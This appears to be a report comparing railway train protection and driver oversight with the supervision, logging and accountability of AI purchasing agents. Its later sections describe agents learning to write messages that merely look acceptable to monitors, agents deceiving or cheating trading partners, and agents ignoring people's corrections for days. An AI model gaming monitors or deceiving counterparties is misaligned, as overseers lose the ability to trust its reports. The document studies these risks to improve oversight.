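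Automation can also move work to other people. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch simulation of grade 2 operation in which drivers and controllers worked together. The traffic controllers' workload rose because the information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing software and procedures.

### Bainbridge's argument

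In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation could make the operator's remaining work harder. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the equipment and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent a year only watching may have become inexperienced again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than on a normal day. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their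 shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people become less effective at monitoring a display after about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

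Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The operators of the time had learned by running plants manually, and automated plants were "riding on their skills", but their successors would never have that practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

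Automation can still make a system safer overall, even if the supervisor catches a smaller share of the mistakes. Suppose an early purchasing agent makes 100 mistakes a year and the employee, who is alert and in practice, catches 80, so 20 get through. A better agent makes only 20 mistakes, but she is now out of practice and catches four, so 16 get through. The company is slightly better off even though her catch rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. But it can no longer count on her to catch 80%, and the mistakes that remain may be the unusual ones that cost the most.

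### What drivers notice when equipment drives

Railway experiments suggest that equipment that enforces a limit affects drivers' attention less than equipment that drives the train. *Level of automation effects on train driver vigilance* compared drivers at four levels of automation by testing whether they noticed a signal failure, either in the first ten minutes or after an hour. Drivers on autopilot were the least vigilant. Those with cab signals and automatic braking for excess speed did about as well as those driving manually. Only the autopilot group showed signs of getting worse over time, and that was a trend rather than a firm result.

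The loss of attention may also be selective. Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, put people in a high-speed train simulator with only two equipment failures per trip, because the six in an earlier experiment might have kept people unusually alert. They froze the simulation at intervals and asked participants about the state of the train. With a form of cruise control, participants concentrated on speed at the expense of other information. With full automation, they spread their attention more widely but knew less about the speed, which the equipment was controlling.

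Boredom and tiredness probably contribute. *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) reports that fatigue increased significantly in a two-hour simulator study of 26 drivers. Dressler and colleagues expect grade 2 driving in Sweden to bring more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill, but they analysed the driver's tasks and did not measure drivers.

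Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, measured how quickly 43 professional drivers reacted to objects on or beside the track. In a simulator, orange or brown cubes appeared 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. They drove under ETCS, under an older German protection system called PZB, and "on sight", when drivers must look for obstacles because they cannot rely on signals to show that the track is clear. Allowing for speed and the size and colour of the cubes, drivers reacted 47% faster on sight than under PZB. For the largest bright cube at 40 km/h, the typical reaction time was 1.4 seconds on sight and 2.9 seconds under PZB, and the train travels 17 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

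People seem to watch more carefully when they know they are the only ones watching. But the on-sight trial always came last, so practice may explain some of the difference. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, and real drivers get no such warning. Reactions were no slower under ETCS than under PZB, although the two trials used different routes. Spending more time looking at a display doesn't necessarily mean reacting more slowly to what is on the track.

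These results are another reason to back up the irrigation company's employee with a spending limit rather than have her watch an agent place the orders. Watching the agent is closer to sitting in the cab of a train on autopilot.

### Cancelling a warning by habit

Attention can also fade when equipment demands a response too often. The British cab warning system sounds the same horn for a caution signal as for a red one. On a busy line, a driver may correctly follow another train for miles under caution signals, pressing a button to cancel the horn at each. The driver can come to press it before thinking about what the signal requires, so the press alone doesn't show whether the driver has thought about the signal. McLeod, Walker and Moray (2005), in *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, drew on an extensive analysis of how drivers use this system and stressed the importance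 of the context in which a driver acts.

A confidential reporter told the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, that drivers were putting stickers over the buzzers across most of one operator's fleet (*Alteration of train automated warning systems*). The reporter called some buzzers intolerably loud. This is one person's account, but the motive is easy to believe, because nearly every warning concerns a signal the driver has already seen.

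Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight drivers, route designers and union safety staff in Britain about automation, including AI-based aids. The interviewees liked the idea of technology that helps drivers read signs and signals, such as a display projected into their line of sight, but few wanted to remove the driver. Two pointed out that drivers have to know where signals and level crossings are well before they see them, and may spend weeks or months learning a new route.

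The interviewers recruited through the drivers' union, so the interviewees' preference for keeping drivers is unsurprising. Still, the railway's existing record is good. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate that British passenger drivers pass one red signal in 43,000. That figure is for people who are driving, and the same reliability shouldn't be assumed of someone who watches equipment drive and expects it to stop.

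### Watching an agent work

A person who supervises an AI agent usually has a trace, a record of the agent's steps and its stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested whether traces help people find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

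In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. Excluding runs that ended in technical trouble or ran out of time, the person and agent together failed one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Like the Cambrian signallers' screen, the trace came from the system it was meant to check. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.

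The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. Even so, a company that judged the interface by speed and users'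 confidence would have thought it a clear success.

Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each did eight online tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an agent from OpenAI, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest. People avoided ten of the 16 types of dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often.

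Much of that success may be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

| Dark patterns | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 70–100% | 91–100% |
| The 5 on which Operator stopped to ask | 20–46% | 25–82% |

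The supervisors did worst on the cases that the agent referred to them, which fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people the hard part. These cases were hard for people working alone too, and supervision still raised the average for the five from 33% to 54%. But a company can't assume that a person will answer an agent's question well.

People also saw less when supervising an agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had done something. The employee could similarly check a quotation for €200 pumps carefully and never learn that another supplier had offered them for €150.

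### What approval rates measure

Outside the laboratory, the simplest measure of supervision is how often people approve what agents propose. *Habituation at the Gate* and Anthropic's data both showed that experienced reviewers and users tend to approve more, which is worrying at first sight.

But a high approval rate may mean only that the agent rarely proposes bad orders. If 98 of 100 proposed orders are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and the copying clerk approves 100%. A 99% rate could come from a careful reviewer who missed one bad order or a careless one who stopped one by luck. The company can interpret the rate only if it knows which orders were bad. Hossain and colleagues knew how many unsafe requests their volunteers approved because they had planted those requests themselves.

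### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

All these experiments lasted hours at most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the damage grows with use, because people who delegate work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a result or do the task themselves. In their view, these people gradually lose the abilities they need to judge the agent, and beginners may never acquire them.

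Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the decline. Developers often use people's reactions to improve their models, and a tired user might approve a confident summary that an alert one would question. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later users have less to question. Developers can cause this unintentionally whenever they use approval as a measure of correctness.

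One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow over many steps. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, people using chatbots, and users' self-reports. To establish that supervising agents causes a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same people over months and compare them with others who did the work by hand.

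The best counterevidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. If review had broken down under the extra volume, the company should have had to revert a larger share.

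However, the share of reverted changes is an incomplete measure. If it stays at, say, 2% while the number of changes rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the company reverts 40 changes instead of 20. The share also leaves out faulty changes that developers repair with a new change instead of reverting, and those whose faults nobody notices. If people notice fewer faults, the share can stay level while more faults remain in the product.

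The measure also doesn't test whether the developers could still do the work without AI. Most of them presumably learned to program before agents were common, so the company may be relying on skills that its next recruits won't have, as Bainbridge feared for automated plants. The results are therefore weak evidence about a slow loss of skill, though they are good evidence against a rapid collapse of oversight, at least in software, where automatic tests catch many mistakes.

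### Fewer alerts and more practice

Because people are bad at watching for rare events, Bainbridge recommended alarms, but warned that too many flashing lights would confuse the operator. The Washington Metro's thousands of weekly alarms had much the same effect. The important measure is the share of alerts that are real. Suppose two of the company's 2,000 daily messages are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones. The employee gets about 42 alerts a day, of which 4% are real. If engineers cut the false flags to 0.2% of harmless messages, she gets about six, of which 31% are real. That change would be worthwhile even if the monitor then missed slightly more harmful messages.

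Another possibility is to give a bored supervisor more to do. TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* reports that a technique for countering monotony raised drivers' workload and led them to rate themselves as more alert and less fatigued. The researchers recorded reaction times less precisely than they had hoped, so it is unclear whether the drivers also noticed more.

Extra work is more useful if it exercises the skill a person would need in a failure. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where manual control was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. The employee could handle one order a week from start to finish. This takes time, and she may get a worse price than the agent would, but she would learn what suppliers currently charge and how they count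 their pumps.

Routine orders would not prepare her for every failure. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. On ordinary days, she could also do what Mitchell and colleagues suggest for reviewers and record her own view before she sees the agent's. If she writes down how many pumps the company needs before she opens the draft order, an order for 5,000 will stand out, and she will have practised her judgement.

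### Planting faults

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. But Bainbridge had warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if the company makes it fail more often to keep them awake. The two positions are compatible if the company plants few faults, tells staff that it does so, and reveals each one straight after the test. The ordering system must also block the planted orders, so that the company does not buy 5,000 pumps when a reviewer misses the error.

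Passing a few tests is weak evidence that the employee rarely misses faults. If she catches all of 10 planted faults, her true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). After 60 without a miss, the limit falls to about 5%, but at one a week that takes more than a year, and her attention may change in that time. Planted faults are therefore more useful for revealing a serious problem than for ruling one out. If she misses four of the first ten, the company needs to change something now.

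Such tests are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and staff who fear for their jobs may learn to spot the tests rather than the errors. A missed fault should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. It may also show that nobody could do the job as the company has designed it.

### When to remove the supervisor

Sometimes the supervisor can't meet one of the four requirements, whatever the company does. An employee who has 12 seconds to stop an order but can't read it that fast has authority she cannot use. Bainbridge wrote that the response to failures that develop within seconds had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

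The company should apply the same rule to its agents. If it can't hold an order long enough for the employee to review it, it should stop listing her as the safeguard, because, like the copying clerk, she may give managers false confidence. It should rely instead on a spending limit that works without her. If no limit would contain the possible loss, the agent shouldn't place that kind of order.

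If the company removes her, it loses someone who might notice things nobody asked her to look for, as a driver on the Cambrian lines did. It can keep some of that benefit by giving warehouse staff, who do not supervise the agents, an easy way to report that the wrong pumps keep arriving.

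## Who can reconstruct what happened, and who answers for it

A warehouse worker who reports that the wrong pumps keep arriving has found a fault, but probably can't say which message caused it or who should pay to send the pumps back. Traceability covers both questions. It includes reconstruction, which means establishing what happened and in what order, and responsibility, which means identifying who has to explain a decision, correct it and perhaps pay for it. A company can have one without the other. For example, it may have a complete log of an agent's messages that doesn't show who answers for them, or a manager who signs for everything the agents do without knowing what they did.

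### A witness with a name

A person who relays messages between agents can explain what happened and answer for it, with little extra work. If 5,000 pumps arrive, the employee who passed on the order can explain that she took "500 units" to mean 500 pumps because the supplier's catalogue listed them singly when she looked. The order went out from her account, so managers know whom to ask. Her memory may be faulty or self-serving, but she can answer questions that the log's designers didn't anticipate.

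This convenience can also put the blame on the person with the least power to prevent the harm. After the Santiago derailment, the courts ended up punishing only the driver, although he had no say in where the railway installed ETCS. An employee with 12 seconds to review an order is in a similar position. If her name is on every order, the company can always blame her and has less reason to ask why she had only 12 seconds.

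The Ladbroke Grove inquiry looked beyond the driver, who had joined the industry only eight months before he passed the red signal and died in the collision. Railway Gazette concluded from Lord Cullen's report that the root cause appeared to be the unsafe track and signal layout British Rail adopted when it rebuilt the approaches to Paddington from 1989 to 1992. The train company also drew criticism for the driver's training.

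### What railways record and report

An event recorder keeps timed records of a train's speed, its braking and the driver's use of the controls in memory built to survive a crash. Under ETCS it also stores messages from the trackside, so investigators can compare the train's authority with what the driver and the onboard computer did. The train that struck another at Fort Totten had no recorder, which is why its speed remains uncertain.

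Someone must also preserve the data. After the Cambrian incident, in which staff overwrote some of the logs, RAIB recommended that the industry capture and keep data that could help explain future software failures. The regulator closed this recommendation in 2024. Stewart describes the main results as a web page and a library of case studies, mostly from outside the railway. Network Rail had treated data capture mainly as a matter of specifying new systems, and left it to the work on another recommendation. RAIB is examining a wrong-side failure of ETCS near Welshpool, also on the Cambrian lines, on 15 September 2026. This investigation may soon show how much has improved.

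Investigators also need to know that an incident happened. British law requires railway companies to notify RAIB when an accident or incident involves their staff or property, according to RAIB's *Leaflet 01* (2012). RAIB may investigate an incident in which nobody was hurt if slightly different circumstances might have led to an accident.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong, and it should list the assumptions behind its conclusion. The Cambrian designers should have listed their assumption that the signallers' screen had its own data path. The irrigation company could write that its agents may order without review because the ordering system enforces the spending limit and every order gives the quantity in single pumps, and name a manager responsible for each condition.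 If 5,000 pumps arrived, the company could find out which condition had failed and ask the manager responsible for it.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

People who fear prosecution have a reason to say little. Before RAIB existed, police and safety inspectors sealed off the scene of a train crash and determined whether anyone had committed a crime. The Independent reported that witnesses at Cullen's inquiry said this encouraged people to "clam up" and take legal advice. Cullen recommended an independent body that would investigate accidents solely to improve safety. Parliament established RAIB through a 2003 Act, and regulations made in 2005 allowed it to start work.

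RAIB's inspectors can enter railway property, seize evidence and require people to hand over records and answer questions. They share physical evidence with the police and the regulator, but not witness statements. The chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary, which keeps RAIB independent of the railway and of the regulator that may have approved the equipment.

The regulator may still pursue responsibility by investigating the same accident for breaches of safety law, according to ORR's *How we investigate incidents*. RAIB cannot order a company to change anything, either. It sends recommendations to the regulator, which must make sure the company considers them.

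If the irrigation company and its supplier disputed an order, they would more likely go to a court or an arbitrator, whose main task would be to decide who pays. Each firm would then have a reason to release only the records that helped its case.

Training can affect what agents write much as fear of prosecution affects what people write. If developers reward agents for messages that look acceptable to a monitor, the agents may learn to write such messages without behaving acceptably. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both the messages between agents and the monitors' scores out of training.

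### What a shared record needs

| What to record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Full messages, and the files and data each agent used | What did each side write, and what did it rely on? |
| Each running copy of an agent, and the person responsible for it | Who sent the order, and for whom? |
| Model version and instructions | What exactly was running, and would it make the same mistake again? |
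| Permissions in force at each step | Did the agent have authority at that moment? |
| A common task identifier | Which entries belong to the same order? |

Messages alone are not enough to reconstruct what happened, because agents also influence one another through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have exposed the mistake.

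Logs need to record identities in similar detail. If ten agents use one purchasing account, the log shows the account but not which agent placed the order or which employee it was working for.

Permissions can change while an agent works. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a days-long negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A log entry containing only "authorised" would hide the error.

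If the company knows the model version, it can run the agent again, but a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the agent repeats the mistake in 30 of 100 trials, the company learns that the mistake is common but not why it happened that day. The log must therefore contain what the agent wrote and did at the time.

A subcontracted job gets its own A2A task identifier, so the irrigation company could put its order number in every message and require suppliers to pass the number on.

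### When every log is complete

Even complete logs may not explain a joint decision. In an August 2026 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues describe three problems. Records may be scattered, or the decisive step may be hard to find in them, and better record-keeping can help with both. In the third case, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Their report is an analysis rather than an experiment.

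Suppose the irrigation company uses 50 pumps a week. Its agent keeps enough in stock to last until the next delivery, so it orders 50 extra pumps whenever the delivery time grows by a week. The supplier's agent adds a week to the delivery time for every 40 extra pumps on order.

1. A new customer leads the purchasing agent to order 40 extra pumps, and the delivery time grows by a week.
2. The purchasing agent orders 50 more to cover the longer wait, which adds another 1.25 weeks.
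3. It orders about 63 more, and so on.

Each increase is 50/40, or 1.25, times the one before. After ten steps, a single increase is 40 × 1.25¹⁰, or about 373 pumps. Every entry in both logs has a sensible reason, and both agents have followed their instructions. The orders grow out of control only because the ratio is above one, and each firm knows only one of the two numbers that make up the ratio. If the supplier's agent added a week for every 80 pumps instead, the ratio would be 0.625, and the extra orders would level off at a total of 40/(1 − 0.625), or about 107 pumps.

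No single agent is at fault in this case. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. For example, the two firms could agree that the supplier will watch for orders that keep growing and will bear part of the loss if it fails to warn the buyer.

### One order, two records

Mistakes with a clearer cause may also not show up in either firm's records alone. Suppose the purchasing agent orders "500 units at list price", and the supplier's agent confirms the order in the same words. The supplier delivers 5,000 pumps and sends an invoice for €1,000,000, which the company's payment system refuses. The company insists that it ordered 500 pumps, while the supplier insists that it delivered what the company ordered.

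| Date | Company's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Agent reads the catalogue, which lists pumps singly | No entry |
| 4 February | No entry | Catalogue changes: one unit is now a crate of ten |
| 5 February | Agent orders "500 units at list price" | Agent receives the order and applies the new unit |
| 5 February | Agent files the confirmation of "500 units" | Agent confirms "500 units" and reserves 500 crates |

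The company would conclude from its own log that the supplier misread the order, while the supplier would conclude from its log that the company hadn't read the catalogue. Someone who read both logs would see that the catalogue changed after the company's agent read it and before it placed the order, and that neither agent stated the unit.

To join the logs, the firms need a common order number, clocks that roughly agree and a reason to believe each other's entries. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities and a tamper-evident log in which each firm signs its own entries. One way to make the log tamper-evident is to give each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the firms exchange their latest fingerprints daily, the supplier cannot later move the catalogue change back to 1 February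 undetected. But the supplier could have entered a false date originally, and its signature would not reveal that.

Even with an agreed timeline, who pays depends on whether the supplier had to announce the change or the company had to check the catalogue again before ordering, and the contract may cover neither. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms agree on the meaning of key terms and have both agents restate the deal in a fixed format before committing. A restatement reading "Quantity: 5,000 single pumps" would have exposed the misunderstanding on 5 February.

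### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys pumps is probably not high-risk, while one that controls the pumps of a public water supply could be.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, to design them so that people can interpret the output, decide not to use it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign competent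 people to oversee them, to keep logs for at least six months and to report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems covered by Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model with a newer one would always count as a significant change.

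IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns deployers that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention. But such a record could still name the copying clerk as the reviewer, so the company would also need evidence of what the reviewer examined, such as the results of tests with planted faults.

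The Act leaves more questions open when several firms' agents act together. Deployers only have to keep the logs they control, so two firms could both comply and still be unable to reconstruct a joint decision. The Act also doesn't specify which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, so the firms' logs might not be compatible. Each firm's overseer may be able to stop that firm's agent but not the other's. Article 25 covers responsibilities along the supply chain, including agreements with companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, but it is uncertain whether an independent agent on the other side of a deal counts as such a part. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on all these articles, which could settle some of the questions.

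### How much to record

Storage is rarely a reason to record less. At 150 words each, the company's 2,000 daily messages take up about 2 megabytes, or less than a gigabyte a year. Privacy and trade secrets are stronger reasons. A full record might contain customers' addresses, an employee's comments about a colleague and the highest price the company would pay for a pump. Article 25 itself protects trade secrets and confidential business information, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

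It would be unwise to let an agent search both firms' logs and trust it to keep secrets. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even when explicitly told to protect it. A safer method replaces sensitive values with placeholders, such as "buyer's limit", and keeps the real values in separate software that releases them only to authorised recipients.

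Each firm could also keep its full log private and give the other only the fingerprints. If they disagreed about an order, both would show an independent examiner the entries for that order, perhaps eight messages out of thousands. The examiner could report the sequence of events without revealing either side's prices, much as RAIB publishes its findings but keeps witness statements confidential.

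This arrangement would miss the spiral of growing orders, because no single order would look wrong. To catch it, the firms would also need to share weekly totals and delivery times, which reveal much less than the messages do. They should agree on all of this before they start trading, because once 5,000 pumps are standing in the yard, one firm will probably have a reason to withhold its log.

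## How far the railway comparison holds for AI agents

Two trains on the same line don't have to negotiate what to record or whom to obey, because the railway decides for both. The irrigation company and its supplier do have to negotiate such things, which is one reason to doubt that railway experience applies to them. The argument from that experience goes like this:

1. Railways came to rely less on a person to carry instructions to the train, and they became safer.
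2. They did this by building the useful parts of that person's work into equipment.
3. Developers can give agents that communicate directly equivalent equipment.
4. Therefore oversight can survive direct communication.

Agents don't have to resemble trains in every way for this to work. They have to resemble them in whatever made the equipment effective.

Railways did become safer, but the accident figures support adding equipment more strongly than they support removing people.

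Equipment took over only part of the person's useful work. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, explain that when equipment cannot meet a safety condition, designers pass the condition to people, usually as a task in the rule book. The British manual of rules for drivers was 948 pages long. Drivers still had to deal with trespassers, animals, floods and fires beside the line.

Railways also gave up some human discretion. The University of Warwick's *Back to the Future*, a set of lecture slides on railway history, quotes a complaint that interlocking "removes the human agent's discretion to act in emergency". After the Clayton Tunnel collision, John Craven of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway warned that working by telegraph would take responsibility away from drivers and make accidents more likely. The later record suggests he was wrong about accidents, but the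 critics of interlocking were right that signallers lost some discretion. Railways accepted that loss to rule out conflicting routes.

Early passengers sometimes rode on the roof, as they had on stagecoaches, and might jump off to retrieve a hat. Besides changing their equipment, railways locked passengers into trains, policed the track, adopted a standard time and narrowed what each member of staff could decide. The Warwick slides call this "circumscription", meaning that railways restricted what could happen until they could plan for it. The list of hazards on a modern railway is therefore short partly because railways made it so, and companies might do something similar for agents. But the irrigation company cannot close off the market for pumps the way a railway could fence its own land.

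### Where a purchasing agent differs from a train

A train can go only where the track leads, so engineers can list the junctions, gradients and speed limits it will meet. But an AI agent buying pumps for a company may come across a supplier nobody there has heard of, a web page with false stock figures, or an unfamiliar kind of contract.

How far railways could automate has depended partly on how open they are. Driverless trains are rare outside fenced-off metros. The main exception Erskine and Milburn describe is Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains, which run through a remote part of Western Australia. The safety regulator accepted the company's case for them, although the project had not solved every problem of watching an open track.

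Train messages also have a small fixed vocabulary. Suppose the company's order form allows 40 approved pumps, any quantity from 1 to 500, and three suppliers. There are then 40 × 500 × 3, or 60,000, possible orders, and software could check every one against the budget before the agent placed any. If the agent may instead write 20 words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible messages, and although most are nonsense, nobody could list the rest.

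A third difference is that AI agents can have a reason to deceive one another. A radio block centre gains nothing by overstating how much track is free, but the supplier's agent works for a company that wants a higher price, and it may write that only 500 pumps are left when there are 5,000. Reid and colleagues also describe a strategy in which an agent is honest in many small deals and then cheats on a large one.

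Competing programs can cause harm without deception. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software not based on language models. Where only two or three sellers competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Each apparently learned from the others' prices that undercutting was unprofitable. An inspector could have read every price and found nothing wrong. Train protection does not show how to catch this, because it was designed to prevent accidents that nobody involved wants.

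Finally, one body usually sets the rules for a railway, whereas a company has no such authority over its supplier. If the supplier refuses to state quantities in single pumps, the company can buy elsewhere but cannot make it comply. The difference is smaller than it looks, because ETCS required many countries to agree on a standard. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both follow a common framework. Agents could probably also work without one body in charge, but they would need common rules.

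### Software that engineers can verify

Verifying software means establishing that it does what its specification requires. Railway engineers break a system's requirements into requirements for each program and then each component, and check every step. The current European standard for this work is *Railway Applications* (2023), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. For the two strictest safety integrity levels, SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard requires fully defined interfaces and highly recommends formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification.

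Engineers have to rely partly on examining the program itself, because testing alone cannot show that it meets SIL 4, the strictest level. After *n* hours without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. SIL 4 can mean one dangerous failure in a billion hours, so a test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take about 342 years.

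A trained model gives them much less to examine. CENELEC lists four problems with machine learning that engineers cannot yet solve.

| Problem | What it could mean for the pumps |
|---|---|
| The training data may leave out situations that arise later | The model has rarely seen a catalogue that counts pumps in crates |
| The model's structure does not show how much the tests covered | A thousand correct orders don't reveal which other orders are safe |
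| The model may have learned the wrong function | It favours the cheapest pump because that was usually right in training |
| A small change in the input may completely change the output | The supplier rewords one line, and the agent orders a different model |

The irrigation company doesn't need a SIL 4 guarantee, because a bad order for pumps rarely kills anyone. To show that fewer than one order in 1,000 is wrong, it would need about 3,000 test orders without a mistake, which is feasible. But the result would hold only for orders like those it had tested, and only until somebody changed the model. The lack of verification therefore matters most for agents that could do serious or irreversible harm.

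### What the safety standards permit

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly. The standards for it have long discouraged AI in important functions, and some accounts describe this as a ban. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska wrote in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022) that the standards "expressly forbid" AI above SIL 1.

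The general international standard, IEC 61508, describes AI as "positively not recommended" above SIL 1, according to Erskine and Milburn, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. CENELEC's 2023 railway standard advises against AI at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Developers may still use it if they document their reasons, and the independent assessor may accept a justified alternative to the approved methods. In practice, developers would have to explain how they had dealt with the four problems in the table, and CENELEC found no generally recognised good practice for doing so.

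A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, explains that accepted standards for verifying AI in railways and similar fields are still at an early stage. The amendment was also meant to clarify that the recommendation against AI concerns the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. An engineer could therefore use a language model to help write interlocking software, and verify the finished program rather than the model, as long as the tool and the program met the standard's other requirements.

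A third edition of IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft of its scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, divides software, including AI, into three classes according to how far known methods can establish that it is safe. The standard would apply to the first class as it stands and to the second with extra requirements from another document. On that basis, a language model that negotiates in free text would probably belong to the third class, which the draft scope does not cover.

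### Trains that would negotiate

In the railway systems described so far, trains do not make agreements with each other. The closest railway equivalent of two companies' agents making a deal would be two trains agreeing which should go first at a junction.

Trentesaux and others have proposed almost exactly that. In their design, trains would negotiate their way across an open network and continually revise their plans to improve safety and efficiency. They found the business case attractive but expected certification to be quite difficult. Haxthausen and colleagues, who discuss the design, judged that this kind of train control had the "least prospects" of ever being certifiable of all the kinds they considered.

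Their reason applies to purchasing agents too. An assessor approves a type of train before it enters service, but a negotiating train would act on beliefs and plans that change afterwards, so the assessor could not examine the resulting behaviour in advance. One train might give way at the junction on Monday and, after updating what it had learned, insist on going first on Tuesday.

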